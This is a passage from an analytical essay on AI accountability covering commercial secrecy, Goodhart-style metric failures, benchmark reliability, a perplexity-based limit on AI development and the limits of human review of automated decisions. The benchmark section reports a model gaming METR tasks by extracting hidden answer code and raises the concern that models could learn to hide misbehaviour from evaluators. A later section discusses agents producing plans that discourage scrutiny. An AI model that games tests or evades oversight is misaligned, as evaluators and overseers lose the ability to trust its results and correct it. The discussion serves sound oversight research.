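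Secrecy can also protect a company from legitimate claims. Copyright holders who suspect that a developer trained a model on their books need to know what was in the training data, which is among the things companies disclose least. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. A developer facing such claims has a strong financial reason to call its data a trade secret, even if competitors would learn nothing valuable from it.

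Commercial secrecy benefits a company most when it has close rivals, so breaking up the largest developers could make the industry more secretive. But customers with several suppliers to choose from can refuse to buy from one that will not answer their questions. Companies that sell to businesses scored well on transparency, which fits this second effect somewhat better, but the index covers too few companies for a confident conclusion.

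### Whether openness would be enough

A critic might reply that human decision-makers are opaque too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but they gave reasons such as quality, and nearly all of them denied that position had mattered. A caseworker who refuses a disability claim may be just as wrong about her own reasons, yet nobody proposes to bar caseworkers from deciding claims because of this.

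This is a good argument against demanding a complete explanation of every output, but it does not excuse secrecy about the model. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can be easier to examine than people, provided that the law requires access to them. An investigator can test a model on the same claim a thousand times with one sentence changed, whereas a caseworker would remember the earlier attempts. To do this, she needs the version that the agency used and the instructions that the agency and its suppliers gave it. A company that withholds access may therefore be a bigger obstacle to her than a network that nobody can read.

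Another objection is that transparency changes little unless someone has the power to act on what is revealed. In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford describe ten limits of transparency as a route to accountability. If an organisation reveals its misconduct and faces no consequences, the public may become more cynical. An organisation can also release so much material that nobody finds the important part, or release it too late to be useful. Ananny and Crawford recommend studying how the whole system of people and machines works, because looking inside the algorithm may show little about who can change it.

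The 2025 index partly supports them. Companies that had disclosed information voluntarily were free to stop, and Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to make them more open about many of the subjects they currently keep quiet about. But disclosure can also lead people to use the power they have. OpenAI's email about Medicare, though late, led to the hearing and the planned law.

The public still does not have a full account of the breach. The government accepted and published the 18 recommendations from the review it ordered. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the full review remained unreleased in November, and that Albanese suggested national security was the reason. Documents released later that month at Senator Fatima Payman's request show that a Services Australia official had also hoped to stop OpenAI from disclosing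 the breach without the government's agreement.

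## How metrics displace human judgement

The information a forum obtains about an AI system is often a number, such as a test score or an approval rate. Deployers also use numbers to guide their decisions. The first claim in premise 5 is that institutions making many decisions in a hurry let such metrics replace judgement.

A metric informs human judgement when someone may overrule it and give reasons, and displaces that judgement when the score alone determines the outcome. Suppose a benefits agency scores disability claims and normally pays at 15 points, and a woman scores 14. The score informs the decision if her caseworker can pay her anyway, noting that the form has no question about fatigue, but it displaces the caseworker's judgement if the software automatically closes the claim. A score can also displace judgement less visibly, when the rules permit exceptions but managers punish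 them. A caseworker who loses her bonus after making three exceptions in a month will soon refuse anyone who scores 14.

Replacing human judgement with a metric is sometimes reasonable. Most countries set the voting age at 18 rather than let officials assess each citizen's maturity. Legislators used their judgement to choose that age, and voters can ask them to defend it. Metrics damage accountability when nobody will defend the number, or when officials treat it as evidence of something it does not measure. Officials running Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, treated a person's averaged income as proof of a debt.

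### Why haste and scale favour numbers

A caseworker might need forty minutes to read a file, but she can compare a score with a threshold in seconds. The agency's director gains even more, because she cannot read 40,000 files but can quickly see that one office refuses twice as many claims as another.

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials turn to quantification when outsiders distrust them. He calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". The US Army Corps of Engineers made its cost-benefit analysis of dams and waterways stricter as railways, power companies and rival agencies attacked its projects. British actuaries, who had less to fear from outsiders, told a parliamentary committee in 1853 that fixed rules could not replace the judgement of an experienced professional.

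In Porter's history, the Corps turned to formulas more because it was distrusted than because it was short of time. Its critics were demanding a justification, as those holding an agency to account should. Pressure for accountability can therefore displace judgement. An official who followed the formula can easily answer a hostile question, while one who made an exception has to defend it. Haste and scale strengthen this tendency but did not create it. AI companies face similar pressure, because regulators, investors and customers who cannot see inside a company ask for scores.

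### What rewards do to a metric

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once the authorities use them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply Goodhart's law to any metric that becomes less reliable once people or systems benefit from raising it.

*Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), by the psychologist Donald Campbell, argues that using a social indicator to make decisions corrupts the indicator and distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. This claim is now called Campbell's law. Campbell cited research on American police forces whose superiors judged them by the share of crimes they solved. Detectives could raise that share by offering leniency to a burglar who confessed to a long list of other crimes. This made the figure less accurate, and the burglars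 who had committed the most crimes could offer the most confessions in exchange for leniency.

AI developers face the same problem when they train a model to score well. OpenAI encountered it with a GPT-4o update that won users' approval by flattering them, and social media companies encountered it when they ranked posts by engagement.

In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how metrics can change the way people think. A person with rich and subtle values enters an institution that offers a simplified, usually numerical, version of them. Value capture occurs when the simplified version takes over that person's reasoning. Applicants to American law schools, for example, once had to work out what kind of legal education they wanted. Many now just try to get into the highest-ranked school that will admit them.

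Nobody in Nguyen's example is cheating, which makes value capture harder to correct than fraud. A manager who manipulates the refusal rate may admit it under questioning, but one who sincerely believes that a low rate is good administration has nothing to hide. If a forum asks her to justify a refusal, she can only cite the target for the refusal rate.

### Why the winner's score is too high

A metric can also mislead when nobody responds to it at all, simply because someone used it to choose. Let each candidate's score S be the sum of its true quality Q and a random error E:

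S = Q + E

Suppose Q and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. S then has variance 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score averages about 3.5 (2.51 × 1.41). Quality and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average half of any score is quality. The winner's expected true quality is therefore about 1.8, and the rest of its score is error.

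| Candidates | Best score | Winner's expected quality | Expected quality of the truly best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Choosing by score still works much better than choosing at random, which would give an expected quality of 0. But the winning score tends to be higher than the winner's quality warrants, and the gap grows with the number of candidates. A provider that trains 100 versions of a model, releases the one with the best test result and advertises that result will overstate the model's quality, even if it reports the result honestly. Fast development makes this worse if it means trying more versions on the same test. An easy remedy is to test the winner again on fresh questions, where its expected score is 1.8.

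*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this selection effect "regressional" and distinguishes it from three other ways a metric can fail. An "extremal" failure occurs when a relationship that holds for ordinary values breaks down at extreme ones. A caseworker who closes ten claims a day may be more efficient than one who closes eight, but one who closes sixty is probably closing them without reading the letters. A "causal" failure occurs when someone changes the metric without changing what it indicates. Offices that decide well tend to have few appeals, but making the appeal form longer could reduce appeals without improving decisions. Only the "adversarial" type involves gaming, in which people exploit the metric for their own aims.

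An investigator who assumes that every misleading score involves gaming will look for a culprit and sometimes find none. Selection can also make scores misleading, and disciplining staff does not correct it. Where gaming is the cause, a new test does little to stop it if the staff know what will be in it.

### Who decides what a benchmark score means

AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, still depend on people's choices about how to run and score them, even though they appear to replace opinion with measurement. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* explains that a score depends not only on the model but also on its settings, the scoring method and the "harness", the software that connects the model to the test.

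METR, a non-profit research group, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated cheating attempts.

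| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

No formula can settle which of these figures to use. Counting cheating as failure gives no credit to a model that might have solved the task honestly. If cheating counts as success, stealing the answer is treated as programming skill, though a forum worried about models breaching security barriers might reasonably see it as evidence of a dangerous ability. METR considered none of the figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied.

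METR also found the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. If future models appeared to misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems to tell whether a drop in recorded misbehaviour reflected better behaviour or better concealment.

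Cheating is only one source of uncertainty. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's estimate of twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest problems, so few remained that could show the limits of its ability. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

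Changing the harness can also alter a score greatly. Suppose a model solves 60 per cent of a set of puzzles with a standard harness, and 95 per cent with one its developer built to help it keep track of earlier moves. Both scores can be correct. A researcher comparing models needs the same harness for all of them, but a customer may care more about what the model can do with its developer's own tools. Quoting only one score favours one of these purposes over the other.

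Sometimes the test itself is wrong. In 2024 OpenAI hired software developers to screen problems for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 of them that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of these, or about 82 problems (16 per cent of the benchmark), had faulty tests that could reject a correct solution. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. For about eighteen months, companies had used small differences in these scores to claim that their models were better, even though a model could lose points for a correct solution or gain them by remembering an answer.

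A benchmark's designers also decide what to leave out. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that METR acknowledges automatic scoring tends to reduce "the need for sensible value judgments" in its tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this favours clear-cut tasks, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much weaker performance on real work. If so, the scores are least informative about work where judgement matters most, such as deciding whether a medical letter supports a claim.

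These scores matter beyond research. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to outdo each other on METR's chart and that investors study it closely. Few investors will read that METR did not consider its three figures for Sol robust. But METR published all three with its reasons, so readers can dispute how it treated cheating.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the company's use of its own AI. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure from the public version of METR's assessment. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see.

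### OpenAI's proposal to limit AI by perplexity

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed using a metric to decide when AI development should stop for safety work. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and for companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. It suggests basing the thresholds on "perplexity", alongside other evaluations.

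Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and, at each step, assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next at step i, then over N tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

Log-perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and a lower figure means better predictions. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by Jakub Pachocki, reports that it fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the recent model.

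Pachocki argues for perplexity because it stays useful longer than other tests. The benchmarks that challenged GPT-3 were too easy by the time of GPT-4, but perplexity has kept falling and new abilities have kept appearing. He expects more abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which. He proposes that developers agree not to pass a first limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

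He admits that perplexity has four weaknesses. Companies use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. It also misses progress made after pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text), including the large gains from letting a model reason in writing before it answers. Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible score, and as models approach it, ever smaller improvements will represent larger gains in intelligence.

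The most serious weakness of a limit based on perplexity may be that it omits later training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's graph as showing little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. By the METR estimates that Lee reports, the time horizon rose 90-fold over the same period, from four minutes to about six hours. Even allowing for noise in those estimates, a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of that increase.

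Better prediction also does not guarantee more correct answers. Suppose two models each choose between two words. The first always gives the correct word a probability of 51 per cent, so it is right every time, with a log-perplexity of 0.67. The second gives the correct word 99 per cent nine times out of ten and 40 per cent the tenth time. It is wrong once in ten, yet its log-perplexity is 0.10, a better score. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows more generally that the model with lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one.

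A binding limit on perplexity would add an unusual form of Goodhart's problem. Developers have so far tried to reduce perplexity, and Pachocki takes their steady gains as a sign that the metric is sound. Under a limit, they would want to make models more capable while keeping perplexity above the limit. They could do so by focusing on later training and longer reasoning, which the metric does not count.

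At least some companies' scores can be compared. Mowshowitz quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, who reported a score of 0.819 for one of his company's models. The score is comparable with OpenAI's because both companies divide text into tokens the same way and OpenAI let Microsoft use its test data. But OpenAI's published scores measure how well models predict its own internal code, so outsiders cannot simply repeat the test. If the industry adopted this version, OpenAI would control the test used to measure every company's models.

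For now OpenAI proposes that perplexity should inform judgement. It says in its post that interpreting shared standards will inevitably require some judgement, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. This avoids letting a flawed number settle the matter, but without a set limit a forum has nothing to enforce.

### The case for formulas

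The strongest argument for metrics is that human judgement is often worse. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts with simple statistical formulas in predicting outcomes such as whether a parolee would reoffend. The formula did at least as well as the expert in nearly all of them. William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2000 with 136 studies of medical and psychological predictions. The formula was clearly better in 63, the two were about equal in 65, and the expert was clearly better in eight.

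Formulas have an advantage partly because they are consistent. A caseworker may judge the same file differently when she is tired or has just read a suspicious claim, while a formula gives the same result every time. Experts also did worse relative to formulas when they had interviewed the person, even though the interview gave them more information.

This evidence weakens the case for letting officials freely overrule a score. Meehl recognised that they sometimes should. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg, it would be silly to trust the formula. But experts see such exceptions too often, and if they overrule the formula too freely, their decisions become less accurate than if they had always followed it.

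In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used New York City records to simulate an algorithm that advised judges on which defendants to release before trial. It could have cut pretrial misconduct, measured mainly by missed court dates, by up to 25 per cent without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people jailed by up to 42 per cent with no increase in misconduct. Refusing to use such a formula also harms people, though they are harder to identify than those harmed by a faulty one.

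Metrics can also expose unfairness. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* points out that building a hiring algorithm forces someone to specify what counts as a good employee. Suppose a company trained its model to favour people who would spend long hours in the office, and the model rejected many mothers. An investigator with the data could retrain the model to predict sales instead and count how many more mothers it would recommend.

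But these studies measured accuracy rather than accountability, and they tested formulas under favourable conditions. Each checked its predictions against a recorded outcome. A disability claim has no such outcome, because whether someone is too ill to work is partly a matter of judgement. People in most of the studies also had little reason to manipulate the formula, whereas claimants, caseworkers and suppliers would all gain by influencing the agency's score. Most of the formulas were simple enough for a court to read, so their success is weak evidence about a language model that nobody can interpret.

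### When a metric helps accountability

A metric helps most when an identifiable person has to defend the decision to use it. If a benefits agency pays claimants who score at least 15 points, a minister should have to explain why the threshold is 15 and not 13, what the score leaves out, and how many people the agency would refuse at each threshold. Then a political judgement that voters can examine, rather than a supplier's default setting, replaces the caseworker's judgement.

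Those who use the metric should also decide how to calculate it before they see the results. METR already had a rule that cheating counts as failure, so it could not pick the estimate for Sol it preferred. A company that tries several harnesses and announces the best score has no such constraint.

Someone who gains nothing from a good score needs to check the scores against other evidence. The agency could have an outside doctor read 200 randomly chosen files in full each month without seeing the scores. If her conclusions began to diverge from the scores, the agency would know that the metric was failing, though not yet whether the cause was gaming or an outdated questionnaire. An embedded evaluator could similarly test an AI company's models on questions the company had never seen.

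The evidence from Meehl and Grove suggests that officials should be free to overrule a metric but required to record each exception. The agency can then check which exceptions were justified and correct the metric accordingly. If 80 of 100 exceptions for fatigue look right a year later, the agency should add fatigue to the form. If only 20 do, it should make such exceptions harder to grant.

The woman with 14 points also needs to see her score and the answers that produced it. A metric that is accurate for 40,000 claims can still be wrong about hers, and the agency's averages will not show the error. She also needs to be able to make her case to someone with the authority to pay her.

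## Whether a human reviewer can correct an automated decision

Organisations often respond to worries about AI by promising to keep a "human in the loop", someone who approves or rejects each result. But according to premise 5, adding a human reviewer does not restore the judgement that a metric has displaced. A caseworker may have the authority to pay the woman who scored 14 points and still refuse, because the caseworker has no time to open the file or trusts the score more than their own reading of it.

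### What a reviewer needs

To correct a wrong decision, a reviewer needs information that does not come from the tool, the skill to decide the case herself, time to examine it, authority to change the result, and freedom to disagree without penalty. If she lacks even one of these, she may be unable to correct the decision. For example, if a tool omits a vital sentence from its summary of a medical letter and the reviewer sees only the summary, a wrongful refusal will look correct to her however skilled she is.

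The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include tools that assess people for public benefits or jobs. Article 14 aims to "prevent or minimize the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights" (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025, *AI and Human Oversight*). Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 adds duties for deployers, who choose the overseers. The table compares both articles with the reviewer's needs.

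| What the reviewer needs | What the AI Act requires |
|---|---|
| Independent information | She must be able to interpret the output and understand the system's limits, but need not see evidence from outside it |
| Skill | Competence, training and awareness of automation bias |
| Time | "Necessary support", with no minimum time |
| Authority | Power to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system |
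| No penalty for disagreeing | Nothing explicit |

The Act is strongest on the reviewer's authority and weakest on the reviewer's time and on penalties, which depend on how an employer runs its office. It is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement.

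These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, such as benefits and hiring tools, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices.

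### Ninety seconds per case

Suppose the benefits agency asks a reviewer to check 300 automated refusals in a working day of 7.5 hours. That gives her 90 seconds per case if she takes no breaks. Reading a file properly takes 40 minutes, so she could read at most eleven a day. If she reads five in full, she has 51 seconds for each of the other 295.

A reviewer with ninety seconds per file may spot a wrong date of birth, but does not have time to find a sentence missing from a summary of a twelve-page letter. To read all 300 files in full, the agency would need 27 reviewers, which would probably cost more than the tool saves.

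If the reviewer read only the claims that fell just short of the threshold, she would miss some of the worst errors. A claimant whose summary omitted the main symptom might have scored only 3 points, so nobody would open the file.

### Following wrong advice

Even with more time, reviewers may accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), an experiment with 27 radiologists. Each radiologist rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale, and saw a suggested rating for each one. The researchers had chosen these suggestions but presented them as the output of a new AI product. The first ten were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

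*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports how accurately radiologists at three levels of experience rated mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestion was correct, all three groups rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right only 19.8 per cent of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8 per cent and very experienced ones 45.5 per cent.

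These radiologists could see the mammogram, were trained to read it and had full authority over the rating. Most reviewers of automated decisions work under worse conditions. According to the review, however, the experiment measured how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how they work with a real tool. Users might soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. The figures also compare correct suggestions with wrong ones, so they do not show how well the radiologists would have done with no suggestion.

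Experience gave better protection against AI errors in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, which falsely marked an aneurysm on some of them. Inexperienced readers judged the falsely marked scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. With so few readers, the result might not hold elsewhere.

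### When people and AI do better together

Experiments on wrong advice show human review at its worst, because reviewers also handle cases where the advice is right. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people performed alone, AI performed alone, and the two performed together.

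The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. A negative number means the combination did worse.

| Comparison | g | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
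| The same, for choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating text, images or other content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People generally did better with AI than without it, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations did better on creative tasks than on decisions, though the gain on creative tasks could be due to chance. Approving or refusing a benefit is a decision, the kind of task where combinations did worse.

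Results depended even more on whether people or the AI performed better alone. In one set of experiments, AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy and people with 55 per cent. Together they reached 69 per cent, which was worse than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

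Showing people an explanation or the AI's level of confidence made no significant difference. This makes it less likely that better explanations will turn a passive reviewer into an effective one. However, the experiments measured performance on tasks that researchers had chosen, and most predate today's language models. They also did not measure whether anyone had to answer for mistakes. Combining a human with an AI might improve that accountability even when it reduces accuracy.

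### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, when they reject advice from an algorithm that they would accept from a person. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to predict how well business students would do, and let them choose whether to base their pay on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform a human.

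In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that ordinary participants relied more on advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. Professional forecasters relied less on algorithmic advice, which made them less accurate. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, lists both automation bias and algorithm aversion as risks.

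A reviewer can make decisions worse even if she catches many mistakes. Suppose a tool gives one of two answers and is wrong in a share e of cases. She overrules it in a share h of the cases where it is wrong and a share f of those where it is right. The final error rate is

e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

This is lower than e only if h/f is greater than (1 − e)/e. If the tool is wrong in 20 per cent of cases, she must be more than four times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. At 5 per cent, she must be more than 19 times as likely, and at 1 per cent, more than 99 times. The more accurate the tool is, the better the reviewer must be at telling wrong answers from right ones, which may partly explain why people made good AI systems worse.

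Some errors, however, do more harm than others. If wrongly refusing a disabled woman does five times as much harm as wrongly paying someone else, and 5 per cent of a tool's refusals are wrong, a reviewer has to be only about four times as likely to overrule a wrong refusal as a correct one to reduce the total harm. She might do so even if her decisions contain more errors than the tool's.

Warning reviewers to be sceptical of an automated tool will not necessarily help. They may catch more of the tool's mistakes but also reject more of its correct answers. They need skill and evidence to get better at telling the two apart.

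### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A reviewer who has decided thousands of claims may lose the ability to decide them well once a tool does it for her. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked for such a loss in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). Four Polish clinics began using AI in late 2021 to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Doctors used it in only some examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

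The share of unaided colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent (of 795) to 22.4 per cent (of 648). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the fall was not due to a lack of training.

The decline may not have been due to AI either. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after AI was introduced, and *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) notes that the later group included fewer women and more sedated patients. The researchers adjusted for the differences they had measured, but others probably remained. They also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what doctors find. Detection of advanced adenomas hardly changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical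 AI, also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

A later Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill among 13 doctors who performed 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. Inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 per cent of examinations before using AI, 39.5 per cent while using it and 36.3 per cent after they stopped. For experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start.

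Both studies' findings may be correct. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill might fade once doctors stop using AI. That would be little help to reviewers, who use the tool every day and need their own judgement while using it. Some of the inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian trial also did few examinations in its last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

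### Supervising AI agents

Agents are harder to supervise than tools that give a single result, because they take many steps, some of which may be impossible to undo, such as deleting a file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents wears down the abilities it requires. A user who has to approve dozens of requests an hour stops reading them closely. She also does less of the underlying work, so she gradually knows less about it. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described the same problem in factories and aircraft, where people are left with only the rare, difficult cases and no longer get the practice that would prepare them.

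Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse, because developers often train models on human approval. A tired user is more likely to approve a plan that is confident and easy to skim, so a model trained on her approvals could learn to produce plans that discourage scrutiny. They base this argument on earlier research and report no new experiment showing that it has happened.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews conducted in July and August 2025 with 17 experienced software developers who used agents at work. Most of them rarely watched an agent while it ran. Some glanced at its reasoning, but one developer said the agent's explanations of its actions were wrong about 10 per cent of the time and still sounded confident.

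The developers put more effort into supervision before and after the agent did its work. They listed actions it must never take, agreed a plan with it and divided the work into small pieces that they could test. Some of this was effective, since a ban on deletions does not depend on anyone noticing one in time. But when they reviewed the results, many assumed that the agent had followed its plan, or that code was correct if it passed its tests. One developer, by contrast, read and approved every line.

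Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and Passi co-wrote both papers, so neither paper independently confirms the other. The developers were also experts supervising work in their own field. Supervision would probably be harder for a caseworker overseeing an agent that gathers evidence from five databases.

### Whether oversight rules make matters worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examines 41 such policies and concludes that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies legitimise faulty algorithms, because when critics object that a tool is unreliable, the government can reply that an official makes the final decision. The tool then stays in use with its faults, and the official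 is blamed if she misses one.

The radiology experiment gives considerable support to Green's first conclusion, but the bird results show that people can improve on AI when they are better at the task than it is. Algorithm aversion does not justify the policies, because a reviewer who rejects good advice is also failing at her job, but it does make it harder to claim that reviewers simply approve whatever the algorithm recommends. Green's second conclusion concerns how governments justify their tools, so experiments on accuracy cannot settle it. A government that had to prove its tool reliable before using it could not justify the tool just by having a person review its decisions.

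In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish explains that when an automated system fails, the nearest human, such as a reviewer, may take the blame even though she had little control over what went wrong. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever the computer was driving, and had cut the number of operators in each car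 from two to one.

The board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to keep them from becoming complacent. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

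The case only partly fits Elish's description. Vasquez neglected a duty she could have performed, and Uber faced some consequences, since it settled with Herzberg's family and the board publicly criticized it. But only Vasquez, who had the least influence over the car's design, received a criminal penalty. Uber could have planned for the most predictable failure, which was that someone with almost nothing to do would stop paying attention. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite a similar warning that in medicine, clinicians and even patients could become scapegoats for AI errors they had no way to understand.

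Fear of blame can push a reviewer towards either automation bias or algorithm aversion, depending on which mistake her employer punishes. If an agency disciplines caseworkers for paying claims that the tool refused, they will follow the tool's refusals. If it disciplines them for missing the tool's mistakes but never for overruling its correct answers, they will overrule it too often. Elish's argument requires only that the reviewer's share of the blame exceed her share of the control, so it can apply even where people don't trust machines too much.

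### Checking the reviewers

An agency can check how well its reviewers perform, most obviously by measuring how often they overrule the tool. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviewers who decide faster and faster while approving as much as before, or who disagree less as the work gets harder. The agency also needs to know how often reviewers are right to overrule the tool, because the same rate can reduce errors or add to them. Suppose two offices each review 10,000 decisions, of which 500 are wrong, and each overrules 200. If 150 of the first office's reversals are right and only 60 of the second's are, errors fall to 400 in the first office and rise to 580 in the second.

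The agency can tell the offices apart by having someone reread a random sample of files blind. The sample must include decisions that the reviewer accepted, because that is where the errors she missed are. In the first office, 350 of the 9,800 accepted decisions are wrong, so a random sample of 300 accepted decisions would contain about eleven errors.

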